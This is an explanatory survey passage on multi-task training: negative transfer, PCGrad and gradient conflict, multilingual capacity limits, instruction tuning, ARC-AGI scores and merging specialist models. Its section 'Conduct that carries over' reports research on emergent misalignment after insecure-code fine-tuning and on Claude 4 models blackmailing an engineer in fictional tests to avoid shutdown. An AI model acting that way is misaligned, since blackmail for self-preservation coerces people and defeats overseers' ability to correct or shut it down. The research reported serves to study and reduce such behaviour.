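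Some experiments have also found transfer beyond the range of the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt, with no further changes to their weights. Each rule had 10 coefficients, which together corresponded to a point on a sphere in 10 dimensions. The training rules came from a cap around one pole. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformers did well only on rules inside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even on rules almost opposite the pole.

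This was not the best strategy for the training rules alone, so the transformers had learned something more general than they needed for training. But in 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere. The rules inside and outside the cap were also all linear functions of the same 10 inputs, so the transformers did not need to discover new features to handle the rules outside it.

A developer who doesn't know which tasks belong together can sometimes find out from the data. Caruana trained a network on 120 artificial functions and found that those with more variables in common shared more of the hidden layer, although nothing in the training had labelled them as related. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that no method can always identify related tasks from the data alone, however many examples each task has. Their result holds even when a single rule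 is best for every task, because some tasks are much more informative than others and the learner can't always tell which. The proof needs the number of tasks to grow exponentially with the number of examples per task, so it has little bearing on a mixture of a few hundred tasks with thousands of examples each. For the cases it covers, Hanneke and Xu recommend using outside knowledge, such as which tasks are most relevant to the target task.

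Even when tasks share structure, training may not use it. In the simplified setting of *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), diverse tasks lead a model to learn the common structure first, after which it learns the distinct parts much faster. But *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a case where sharing failed without any obvious gap in coverage. A network that had trained on several tasks together, and had a unified representation for them, was then fine-tuned to learn about new entities. Fine-tuning on combinations of tasks that included one about distances gave worse results than fine-tuning on a single task. The network appeared to store the new entities outside the shared representation, where it couldn't use them for its other tasks. The evidence is correlational, and this problem differs from gradient conflict, in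 which two tasks require opposing changes to the same weights.

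## When does training on many tasks do harm?

Training on many tasks does harm when the resulting model is worse at one of them than a model trained on that task alone. This is negative transfer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, define transfer for a task k as

transfer = E_k(joint model) − E_k(single-task model)

where E_k is the score on unseen examples of the task. One model can show transfer in both directions. The researchers trained a network on 20 tasks, each of which was to sort pictures from one category into five classes. Compared with separate networks, it was 3.5 points more accurate on fish and 8.8 points less accurate on fruit and vegetables.

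### What to hold equal

How much harm joint training appears to do depends on which single-task model the joint model is compared with. If the joint network is bigger, as Kaiser and colleagues' was, its size may hide some of the harm. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) avoided this in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* by comparing networks of the same size. They also tuned the training settings on the single-task networks and reused them for the joint ones, so that a badly trained single-task network couldn't make joint training look good.

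Data and compute are harder to control for, because no comparison can hold both equal. Suppose a model trains on 100 billion tokens, half English and half Hindi. An English-only model trained on 50 billion tokens gets the same amount of English with half the compute, while one trained on 100 billion tokens uses the same compute but gets twice as much English. If the joint model does better on English than the 50-billion-token model, the Hindi text has improved its English. If it does worse than the 100-billion-token model, we learn only that more English would have been more useful than the Hindi. The Atari-only model that beat Gato had an advantage of this kind.

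A developer may also accept some harm in exchange for a smaller system. In one of Royer and colleagues' experiments, several joint networks beat the specialists at estimating depth in a picture, but none beat them at dividing the picture into regions. Each joint network had about half as many parameters as the two specialists combined.

### Capacity, data and the size of losses

One cause of negative transfer is limited capacity. Tasks that need different features share a fixed number of weights, and a small network may not have room for all the features. When Royer and colleagues varied the width and depth of their networks, joint training generally did better relative to single-task training as the networks grew. For one pair of image collections, photographs and sketches, joint training hurt performance in smaller networks and improved it in larger ones.

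Joint training can also harm a task that has much more data than the others. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, fine-tuned T5, a language model that gives every answer as text, on a standard collection of English tasks. Two of these, RTE and MNLI, involve judging whether one passage follows from another. Joint training raised accuracy on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, from 59.3% to 68.5%, but lowered it on MNLI, which has nearly 400,000, from 80.6% to 79.0%. A task with so much data has less to gain from the others but still shares the network with them.

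The losses may also differ in size. If one task's loss is around 10 and another's is around 0.1, training on their sum mostly reduces the larger one. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained a network on three tasks using pictures of streets: labelling each pixel, separating individual objects and estimating depth. When they added the three losses without weighting them, the results were 10.6% worse on average than those of separate networks. They then multiplied each loss by a fixed weight and tried 20 sets of weights. The best set gave results 1.4% better than those of the separate networks. Picking the best of 20 runs makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the data and the network hadn't changed, so better weights were enough to remove the harm.

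### Gradient conflict and PCGrad

The most studied explanation is gradient conflict. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the losses on two tasks. Each gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and a small step in the opposite direction reduces that task's loss fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity, g₁·g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|), is negative. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

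A network with only two weights might have g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Then g₁·g₂ = 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1, so the tasks conflict. Ordinary training adds g₁ and g₂ and moves the weights in the direction (0, 1). For a small step, each task's gain is proportional to the dot product of the step and that task's g. This product is (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0 for task 1 and (0, 1)·(−1, 1) = 1 for task 2, so only task 2 gains.

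Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each g the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (0.5, 1.5). Task 1 now gains 0.5, and task 2 still gains 1. With more tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for every conflicting pair, in random order. It leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

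Some of this improvement comes from taking a longer step, because (0.5, 1.5) has length 1.58 and (0, 1) has length 1. If we shorten the new step to length 1, task 1 gains 0.32 and task 2 gains 0.63, for a total of 0.95, slightly less than the plain sum's total of 1. In general, for very small steps of a given length, no direction reduces the total loss faster than the plain sum does.

Yu and colleagues accept that conflict between two tasks' gradients is harmless by itself, but argue that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step. Because of the curvature, its task improves less than the gradient predicts, and the other task worsens more.

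On Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks, a network trained with PCGrad learned all of a set of 10 tasks and about 70% of a set of 50. With ordinary training, a single network failed to learn half the tasks in either set. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but it needed about 2 million more samples of experience for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

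### Weighted sums and sampling

A simpler remedy is to give each task a fixed weight, as Yang and colleagues did, and minimize w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each w is a task's weight and each L is its loss. Changing how often each task appears in the training data has almost the same effect.

Suppose one dataset has 9 million examples and another has 1 million. Sampling in proportion to size gives the smaller dataset 10% of the training. Equal sampling gives it 50%, but each of its examples then appears nine times as often as an example from the larger dataset, and the model may start to memorise the smaller dataset. Sampling in proportion to the square root of each size is a compromise that gives the smaller dataset 25%.

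PCGrad's step is itself a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, with weights that change during training. In the example above, its step of (0.5, 1.5) equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is always true, with some randomness in the weights if there are more than two tasks. PCGrad is therefore worth using only if recalculating the weights at every step works better than choosing good ones at the start.

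PCGrad takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient for every task. When Kurin and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as minimising the plain sum of the task losses. On the 50 Meta-World tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

### Whether removing conflict helps

Kurin and colleagues tested PCGrad and several similar methods on three image datasets and on Meta-World. None consistently beat simply summing the task losses, once that baseline had the usual protections against overfitting and unstable training. On Meta-World, these included putting the rewards on a common scale. Kurin and colleagues believe Yu and colleagues' plain baseline did so badly because it lacked this step.

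Royer and colleagues then compared the special methods with tuned weights. To find good weights, they trained 12 networks in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with altered copies of the best. One test was to recognise 345 kinds of object in six styles of image, from photographs to quick drawings. In a small network, tuned weights gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, equal weights 46.8% and PCGrad 42.8%. This test may be unfair to PCGrad, whose designers intended it for several tasks rather than one task in several styles. Another test, on eight groups of face attributes, was closer to that intended use. There, equal weights, tuned weights and the four best special methods, including PCGrad, scored within 0.2 points of one another.

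Royer and colleagues also counted how often gradients conflicted. Models with very frequent conflicts performed poorly, but below that level the amount of conflict didn't track performance. Conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling. Network size hardly affected the number of conflicts, but it strongly affected how well joint training compared with single-task training. If conflict were the main cause of the harm, changing the network's size should have affected both.

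Mueller and colleagues' 2024 experiments suggest why gradient conflict is such a poor guide to whether joint training does harm. They trained a few of the 20 picture-sorting tasks, each alongside different sets of companion tasks. More conflict made training go worse by several measures, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on unseen pictures. For the fish task, accuracy was highest with the companions whose gradients were least aligned with its own. The benefits and harms of joint training also appeared within the first few passes through the data, when the joint and single-task networks had the same training loss, so a failure to finish reducing that loss can't explain them.

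Those networks had a separate head for each task, whereas Gato and language models share all their weights between tasks. In 2022 experiments with T5, Mueller and colleagues found similar conflict between gradient directions, and similar transfer, with and without separate heads, although sharing all the weights might be expected to cause more conflict. When they removed the text that identifies each task, conflict late in training fell slightly and the scores got worse.

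Large language models may not have much conflict to remove. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while pretraining models of up to a billion parameters. The cosine similarity between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 across six languages, and was mostly positive across six kinds of English text. PCGrad had so little to correct that it did about as well as ordinary mixing. Li and colleagues got better results by adjusting each dataset's share during training, which reached the ordinary mixture's accuracy 1.9 times as fast with English and Hindi. The type of training also matters. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports much more interference when language models learn from example answers than when they learn by reinforcement.

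Differences in the size of tasks' gradients seem to matter more than differences in their direction. In a model that both interprets and produces images, *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found that the two tasks' gradients were almost at right angles but very unequal in size, so PCGrad left the imbalance in place. Balancing the sizes didn't solve that model's problems with producing images either. When Yang and colleagues compared 19 sets of task weights, the sets that gave the tasks gradients of similar size did best. Changing the task weights can't alter the angle between two gradients, so those improvements didn't come from reducing conflict.

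Researchers are still developing methods like PCGrad. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the criticism that earlier gains came from badly tuned baselines, but uses a related method to combine gradients from different wordings of the same task. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) saves memory by resolving conflicts one block of weights at a time.

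The best evidence for PCGrad still comes from simulated robots. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) retested five methods and found PCGrad among the top two when training on 10 tasks. It also did well on 50, though its lead was much smaller when the tasks' rewards had similar scales. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found that methods of this kind matched or beat ordinary training in every setting. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kurin and colleagues on the same benchmark, unless the teams differed in how carefully they stabilised ordinary training.

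Conflict may also matter more in these experiments because researchers score the agents on their training tasks, so anything that makes training more effective directly improves the score. In image classification, by contrast, a network can fit its training pictures less closely and still do better on new ones.

### Languages competing for capacity

If we treat each language as a task, the most thorough measurements of tasks competing for capacity come from multilingual models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

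To measure how one language affects another, they noted the loss that a model trained only on the target language reached after 42 billion tokens, then found how many tokens a model trained half on each language needed to reach the same loss. If it needed 84 billion, 42 billion of those were in the target language, so the other language had made no difference and the score was 0. Needing 63 billion would give a score of 0.5, and needing 105 billion a score of −0.5. A positive score means that the model needed less text in the target language, but not necessarily less compute. At a score of 0.5, it needed 31.5 billion tokens of that language instead of 42 billion, but training on all 63 billion tokens took 50% more compute than training the single-language model.

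Longpre and colleagues measured how training on one language affected another for 80 pairs of languages, and estimated the effect for the rest. Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped one another. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so interference was more common than help. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. One language often helped another without being helped in return, and across all pairs the effects in the two directions were not significantly correlated.

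They also fitted a formula for the loss on each language when a model learns K languages at once:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens per language, and L∞, A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If the number of languages quadruples while N and D stay the same, the capacity term grows by 16%, because 4^0.11 is about 1.16. The data term shrinks by about 5%, because training on one language helps the model with others. Which change is larger depends on the size of the model and the amount of data.

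A developer can avoid the harm by using a larger model. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model can take on four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by text, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute. The joint model therefore saves only about 4% of the training compute, but it replaces four models with one that is 1.4 times as large as each of them. The estimate assumes that every language has an equal share of the text. A developer who grouped related languages together might get more out of separate models.

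The advantage of starting from a general model also disappears as data increases. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model with 2 billion parameters on one language at a time, and compared it with models trained on that language from scratch. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A general model can therefore learn faster at first and still end up worse than a specialist that has enough data.

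### Giving tasks some weights of their own

If tasks are competing for weights, a network can give them partly separate ones. A mixture-of-experts layer, the kind that MultiModel used, does this without requiring a designer to decide which tasks should share. A router scores the layer's sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Only those with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

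y = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x)

Here x is the token's representation, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, p_i(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the selected experts. If a layer has 64 experts with 10 million parameters each, the experts have 640 million parameters in total. If the router picks two experts per token, each token uses only 20 million of these parameters, plus those in the small router, so the network gains capacity with little extra computation.

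Separate experts also limit interference. In the basic design, an expert's weights change only in response to the tokens it processes. If Hindi text and computer code go to different experts, their gradients can't conflict in those experts, although they can still conflict in the router and the rest of the network, which both tasks share. But the router works token by token and may send both to the same expert. The design also requires keeping all the experts in memory, and each one learns from fewer examples, which loses some of the benefit of pooling data across tasks.

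On the 20 picture-sorting tasks, Yu and colleagues reported 67.7% accuracy for separate networks, 71% for one shared network with PCGrad, and 74.7% for a routing network, which sends different tasks through different modules. Combining routing with PCGrad raised accuracy to 77.5%, so the two methods seem to be at least partly complementary.

The evidence from robot control is less encouraging. A mixture-of-experts method called MOORE, which forces its experts to learn distinct features, had a published success rate of 88.7% on 10 Meta-World tasks. McLean and colleagues got 83.2% when they reran it, slightly below the 84.9% of an older modular design. They also found that earlier papers had compared methods trained with different reward functions, which made the published rankings unreliable. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, an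 ordinary network eventually beat the specialised multitask designs on 10 tasks, but those designs became more useful as the number of tasks grew. We would expect this if an ordinary network has enough capacity for a few tasks but not for many.

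## How did language models come to do tasks they were not trained on?

Language models learned most of their tasks by predicting text that people had written for other purposes, whereas MultiModel and Gato learned tasks that their designers had chosen and prepared. Researchers then found that briefly training language models on written instructions made them much better at kinds of task left out of that training. This was early evidence of zero-shot transfer, although the pretraining text probably contained many of the tasks in some form.

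### Tasks inside ordinary text

A language model like GPT-3 trains on the same loss as Gato, but without the mask, so every token contributes to the loss. Suppose a web page contains the sentence *The French word for cheese is fromage*. To predict the last word, the network has to use the words before it, which include both an input (*cheese*) and a description of the task. Its loss on *fromage* is the same as that of a translation system trained on this pair, though nobody has to label the sentence or identify it as an example of translation. In the same way, a film review followed by a star rating is an example of judging opinions, and an article followed by "TL;DR" and a short version is an example of summarising.

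A system that does many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). A language model estimates p(next words | preceding words), which is the same quantity when the preceding words contain the input and the task. A perfect predictor of text would therefore do every task that appears in text, but only as well as the people who wrote the text. If most pages about a question give the same wrong answer, the model learns that answer.

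Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on millions of web pages. One test, CoQA, consists of conversations about a passage. GPT-2 received the passage and the questions and continued the text. It scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of how well its answers' words overlapped with the correct ones, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems, without using any of the test's 127,000 or more training examples.

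A year later, GPT-3 made more use of the prompt. If a user writes three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model is likely to continue with the fourth translation, without any change to its weights. Predicting text can teach this skill too, because documents are full of lists and tables, and the first nine rows of a table help to predict the tenth. Gato's context was too short to hold examples of its tasks in this way, but a translated word takes only a few tokens, so several examples fit in a prompt.

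Learning from examples in the prompt is an extreme form of faster learning, not zero-shot transfer. Without examples, GPT-3 was much worse at answering questions and at judging whether one passage follows from another. Its answers also depended heavily on wording. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tried ten wordings of RTE, a test of such judgements with two possible answers. One wording gave an accuracy of 58.8%, while the other nine were close to guessing, with a median of 53.0%.

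Sanh and colleagues also questioned how much of GPT-3's ability came from tasks hidden in ordinary prose. Many websites list trivia questions with their answers, the same data a developer would collect to train a question-answering system. They suspected that such pages explain much of what looks like zero-shot transfer. If so, the models had already trained on some of these tasks, though nobody had recorded which ones.

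### Written instructions in place of labels

T5, which Google researchers released in 2019, showed how to turn labelled tasks into text generation. A developer adds a short prefix to each input, such as "translate English to German:" or "summarize:", and the model writes its answer as text. It writes the name of the class for a classification task, and a number such as "3.8" to rate how similar two sentences are. Every task uses the same network and loss, with no separate heads, so a developer can add a task without changing the model's architecture.

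T5's prefixes were almost command tokens, because each task always had the same one. Sanh and colleagues observe that models trained with one fixed format typically can't handle new wordings or tasks that the format can't express. In 2021 two teams instead trained models on many tasks with varied written instructions, a method called instruction tuning.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues created a model called FLAN by fine-tuning a Google language model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets. They wrote ten instructions for each dataset, some of which reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion.

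The researchers sorted the datasets into 12 families, such as translation, summarising and reading comprehension. To test FLAN on one family, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the others. Some families overlap, so they sometimes left out two. For instance, when they tested whether FLAN could judge if one passage follows from another, they also left out the datasets about recognising paraphrases. Leaving out a whole family is a much stricter test than leaving out a single dataset, because a model trained on five sets of inference questions has little left to learn for a sixth.

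In zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no examples, FLAN outperformed GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples and FLAN was given none. These counts use the instruction that worked best on separate labelled questions, so they are slightly generous for a zero-shot test, but Sanh and colleagues believe GPT-3's published scores had the same advantage. FLAN gained little on tasks that already consisted of continuing text. On seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to, most of them written as unfinished sentences, it beat the untuned model on only three.

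Sanh and colleagues' model, T0, was much smaller, with 11 billion parameters, and started from a version of T5. They held out four families of tasks at once, so they could test a single model on all the unfamiliar tasks. They collected instructions through an open call to researchers, and 36 people contributed prompts in a wide range of styles. In one prompt, the user poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

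T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The researchers reported its median score across all the prompt wordings, which is a fairer measure of what an ordinary user would get. They also tested T0 and two versions trained on more datasets, using 14 tasks from BIG-bench, which includes logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. On 13 of the tasks, at least one of the three beat all the ordinary language models in the comparison.

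### What made instruction tuning work

Wei and colleagues held out three families of tasks and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out families rose with almost every family they added and was still rising at seven. The exception was sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), which added little. This agrees with the theory that training on diverse tasks helps a model do new ones, but the experiment doesn't isolate diversity, because each new family also brought more datasets. Similarly, when Sanh and colleagues went from 39 to 49 and then 55 training datasets, the median score rose at both steps on all five datasets they tested.

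The form of the instructions also mattered. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. For a second version, they added the name of the dataset, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." For a third, they used a full request to translate the sentence into French. The first two versions did substantially worse than the third on held-out task families. This is unsurprising for the first version, which was not given instructions until the test. But the second did worse even when it was tested with dataset names. It had the same problem as MultiModel with a *To-Spanish* command, because the name of an unfamiliar dataset doesn't explain what to do. An instruction consists of words the model already learned in pretraining, so it can take the place of the new head that the theory of transfer requires.

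Varying the wording of prompts also helped, at least for T0. Training with just one prompt per dataset greatly improved on the untuned model. Raising the average to 5.7 prompts per dataset increased the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and usually made T0 less sensitive to wording. Wei and colleagues saw almost no benefit from extra prompts, perhaps because their prompts were more alike.

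The two teams disagree most about model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models on held-out tasks and made the three smaller ones worse. The researchers suggested that about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. But T0's method improved a model with only 3 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether instruction tuning helps. Sanh and colleagues put the difference down to their more varied prompts and to T5's pretraining, in which the model learned to fill in missing pieces of text.

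### Tests built from new problems

Few researchers could repeat these experiments on a leading model today. Developers now fine-tune on as many kinds of task as they can collect and add reinforcement learning in several domains. The pretraining text also contains many public tests, often with the answers. Wei and colleagues checked for this overlap and found no sign that it had changed their results much, but the problem grows with the amount of text. To hold out a whole family of tasks properly, a developer would have to remove every trace of it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Otherwise, a high score on a familiar test could come from transfer, training on the task, or memorized answers.

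One alternative is to write problems that nobody has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains three sets of them. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but between two and ten people tried each one, so an average person could score well below 100%.

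In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third set, which consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games.

The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
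| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

The best models have now almost completely solved all three sets. But a model that does well on the puzzles may still do badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score about the same on the two sets of puzzles, yet one scores 2.6% on the games and the other 72.4%.

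Some of the variation may come from the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, but it reached 99.9% with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning between requests. So a low score can reflect a model's difficulty in keeping track of what it has discovered, as well as in discovering it.

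Strictly speaking, these tests measure how quickly a system learns, because the puzzles come with examples and the player gathers its own data in the games. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well by that standard. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they needed. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used that to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

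It is harder to say how widely the skill applies. The scored games aren't public, so models probably didn't succeed by memorising answers. But other games in the same format are public, and a developer could train a model on those or on imitations of them. The scored games would then be new tasks of a familiar type, whereas FLAN was tested on types of task that its instruction tuning had left out entirely. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

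### Conduct that carries over

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations that look nothing like the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen.

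Training on secure code didn't cause the same harm, so fine-tuning on code isn't the cause. Training on insecure code didn't cause it either when the data presented the code as educational. The code was still flawed, but an assistant that writes it for a lesson isn't mistreating the user. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant they were, and to have applied it well beyond programming.

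Good conduct can carry over to new situations in the same way, but less reliably. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, and the researchers concluded that it hadn't carried over to situations where the model uses tools and acts on its own.

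The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced dilemmas similar to those in the test and declined to misbehave. This only reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour in the test from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it dropped to about 1%.

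A quite different dataset worked just as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also misbehaved least in a broader automated audit. By far the most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left this step out, the rate went back up to 19%.

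Researchers got a further improvement without using any example conversations about dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

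Kutasov and colleagues think that reasons carry over better than examples of good behaviour alone. That would also fit the result with educational code, where the code's purpose made the difference. But they say they can't fully explain why their methods work, and they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct was tied to one character.

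Anthropic's researchers still regard this as an unsolved problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Results are more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents tackled one fault at a time and had public tests to measure their progress, which is easier than giving a model a character that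 holds up in every situation.

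## Is it better to train skills together or to merge specialists?

After pretraining, a developer who wants one language model to be good at mathematics, code and tool use can either train it on all these skills together or train a specialist for each skill and then combine the specialists into one model. In the most direct comparison, on a small model, the two methods gave similar scores, but training everything together took much less computation. Other studies from 2026 found that some skills suffered when a model learned several at once, and several large open models are now made by combining specialists.

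Training skills together and merging specialists both produce a general model with one set of weights. The studies mainly test whether that model matches specialists on the kinds of task used in training, and they provide little evidence about how it performs on new kinds.

### Which models took which route

Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. For mathematics the program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for code it runs tests.

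In mixed training, each batch contains problems from every domain, and each problem uses the checker for its domain. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used mixed training, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists separately and then combined them. A developer can also train one model on each domain in turn, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron-Cascade.

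*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards combining specialists. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten specialists. Kimi K3 learned from nine, which differed in domain and in how much reasoning they did. NVIDIA added specialist teachers in Nemotron-Cascade 2 to recover abilities the model had lost while training on one domain after another.

### Merging weights

If the specialists all started from the same model, a developer can combine them by arithmetic. Subtracting the starting weights from a specialist's weights gives the changes that its training made. A method called task arithmetic adds these changes to the starting model:

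θ_merged = θ_base + Σ_k α_k (θ_k − θ_base)

Here θ_base stands for the starting weights, θ_k for the weights of specialist k, and α_k for the share of that specialist's changes to keep. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.53 in the mathematics specialist and 0.49 in the code specialist. Keeping both changes in full gives 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.52. Keeping half of each gives 0.51, the average of the two specialists' weights.

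Merging can go wrong because the merged model applies every specialist's changes to every input. When a layer processes a mathematics problem, the code specialist's changes also alter its output. Some methods reduce this interference by dropping small changes, or by resolving conflicts where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each layer's weights to keep its outputs as close as possible to each specialist's. It compares them on the inputs the layer receives when that specialist reads its own answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the method needs no further training.

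Merging mathematics and code specialists based on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced a model that averaged 61.1% on seven tests. The mathematics specialist averaged 59.8% and the code specialist 53.6%, but each is weak in the other's domain, so their averages are fairly easy to beat. Using the right specialist for each test would give 62.8%. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the merged model scored 38.3% against the specialist's 43.3%. Still, the merged model performs close to both specialists with one set of weights.

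### Distilling several teachers into one student

The other way to combine specialists is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the specialists act as teachers for a single student model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an answer.
2. The system selects the specialist for that problem's domain.
3. The specialist reads the student's answer and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
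4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

A common form of the objective is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t D_KL( p_θ(· | x_i, y_i,<t) ‖ p_k(i)(· | x_i, y_i,<t) )

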